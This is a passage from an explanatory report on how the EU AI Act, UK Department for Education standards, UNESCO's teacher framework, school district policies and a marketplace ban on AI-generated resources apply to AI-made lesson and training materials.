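The EU's AI Act (2024) reserves many of its strictest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. In education, these are deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what people have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The list covers vocational training, so a program that marks trainee teachers' assignments would probably count as high-risk, while one that only writes the module they study would not. An AI tutor that evaluates answers and uses the results to steer a pupil's learning could also count.

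For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to make human oversight possible and to help overseers stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are more specific than a general instruction to check output, but a school could comply without knowing what share of errors its overseers catch. The original text applied the duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. The duties do not apply to a tool that only drafts lessons.

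Two other parts of the Act are more relevant to teaching material. From February 2025, it required organisations that use AI to take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, whatever the system's risk level, so it applied to a school using an AI lesson planner. The Commission's 2025 proposal would replace this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. The Act's disclosure rule, which the original text applies from August 2026, covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This would probably exclude a worksheet but could include a government's education plan. Publishers need not disclose AI's role if a person has reviewed the text, which might mean only a quick skim, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

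The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI, first published in January 2025, are mainly for developers and suppliers and cover areas such as filtering harmful content, security, privacy and testing. They set no maximum error rate for a lesson, so a product could meet them and still generate fabricated references. The department's general guidance leaves responsibility for a document's quality with the person who produces it and their organisation, but does not specify how carefully a teacher should check a worksheet.

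UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) is meant to help governments design teacher training. It describes 15 competencies in five areas, including ethics and teaching methods, at three levels of difficulty. A training module on AI could follow it closely even if an LLM wrote the module and nobody checked it. England's framework for initial teacher training and new teachers, in use since September 2025, has more force because accredited providers must cover its content. The Education Endowment Foundation reviewed the evidence behind this framework, but did not review every slide and scenario that providers build from it.

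### Local rules and a marketplace ban

Schools also make their own rules. Louisville's district already had a web page describing AI as a tool rather than a replacement for educators when Farnsley handed out its planner. Houston ISD's *AI Guidebook* includes guidelines for staff. Such documents help only if somebody has the time and the duty to act on them. A short, useful rule for a planner could require a named person who did not make the pages to read the final proof and sign it before printing.

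The Texas Education Agency's *Local Review of Classroom Instructional Materials* (2025) explains how parents can use a state law to request a review of the materials a school is teaching with. Parents normally make a request after pupils have used the material, so the process is a way to correct errors rather than prevent them.

In October 2026, Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace for lessons and worksheets, said it would prohibit AI-generated resources (Altavena, 2026, *We found what looked like AI slop on Teachers Pay Teachers*). Schimke mentions an alphabet worksheet with a missing letter and a poster that showed the inventor of the potato chip as a firefighter in a gas mask. Sellers must follow the ban to use the site, but it does not apply to materials teachers make for themselves. Some sellers object that the restrictions, which come with changes to how they earn money, will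 make it harder to earn a living there.

The marketplace can probably remove products with errors such as gas masks and missing letters. Fluent AI-written text is harder to identify, since the German trainees recognised AI-written comments only slightly more often than chance. It is also hard to classify work that a seller drafted with an LLM and then mostly rewrote. A rule based on accuracy would avoid both problems and cover human mistakes, but the company would have to pay people who know the subject to read what it sells.
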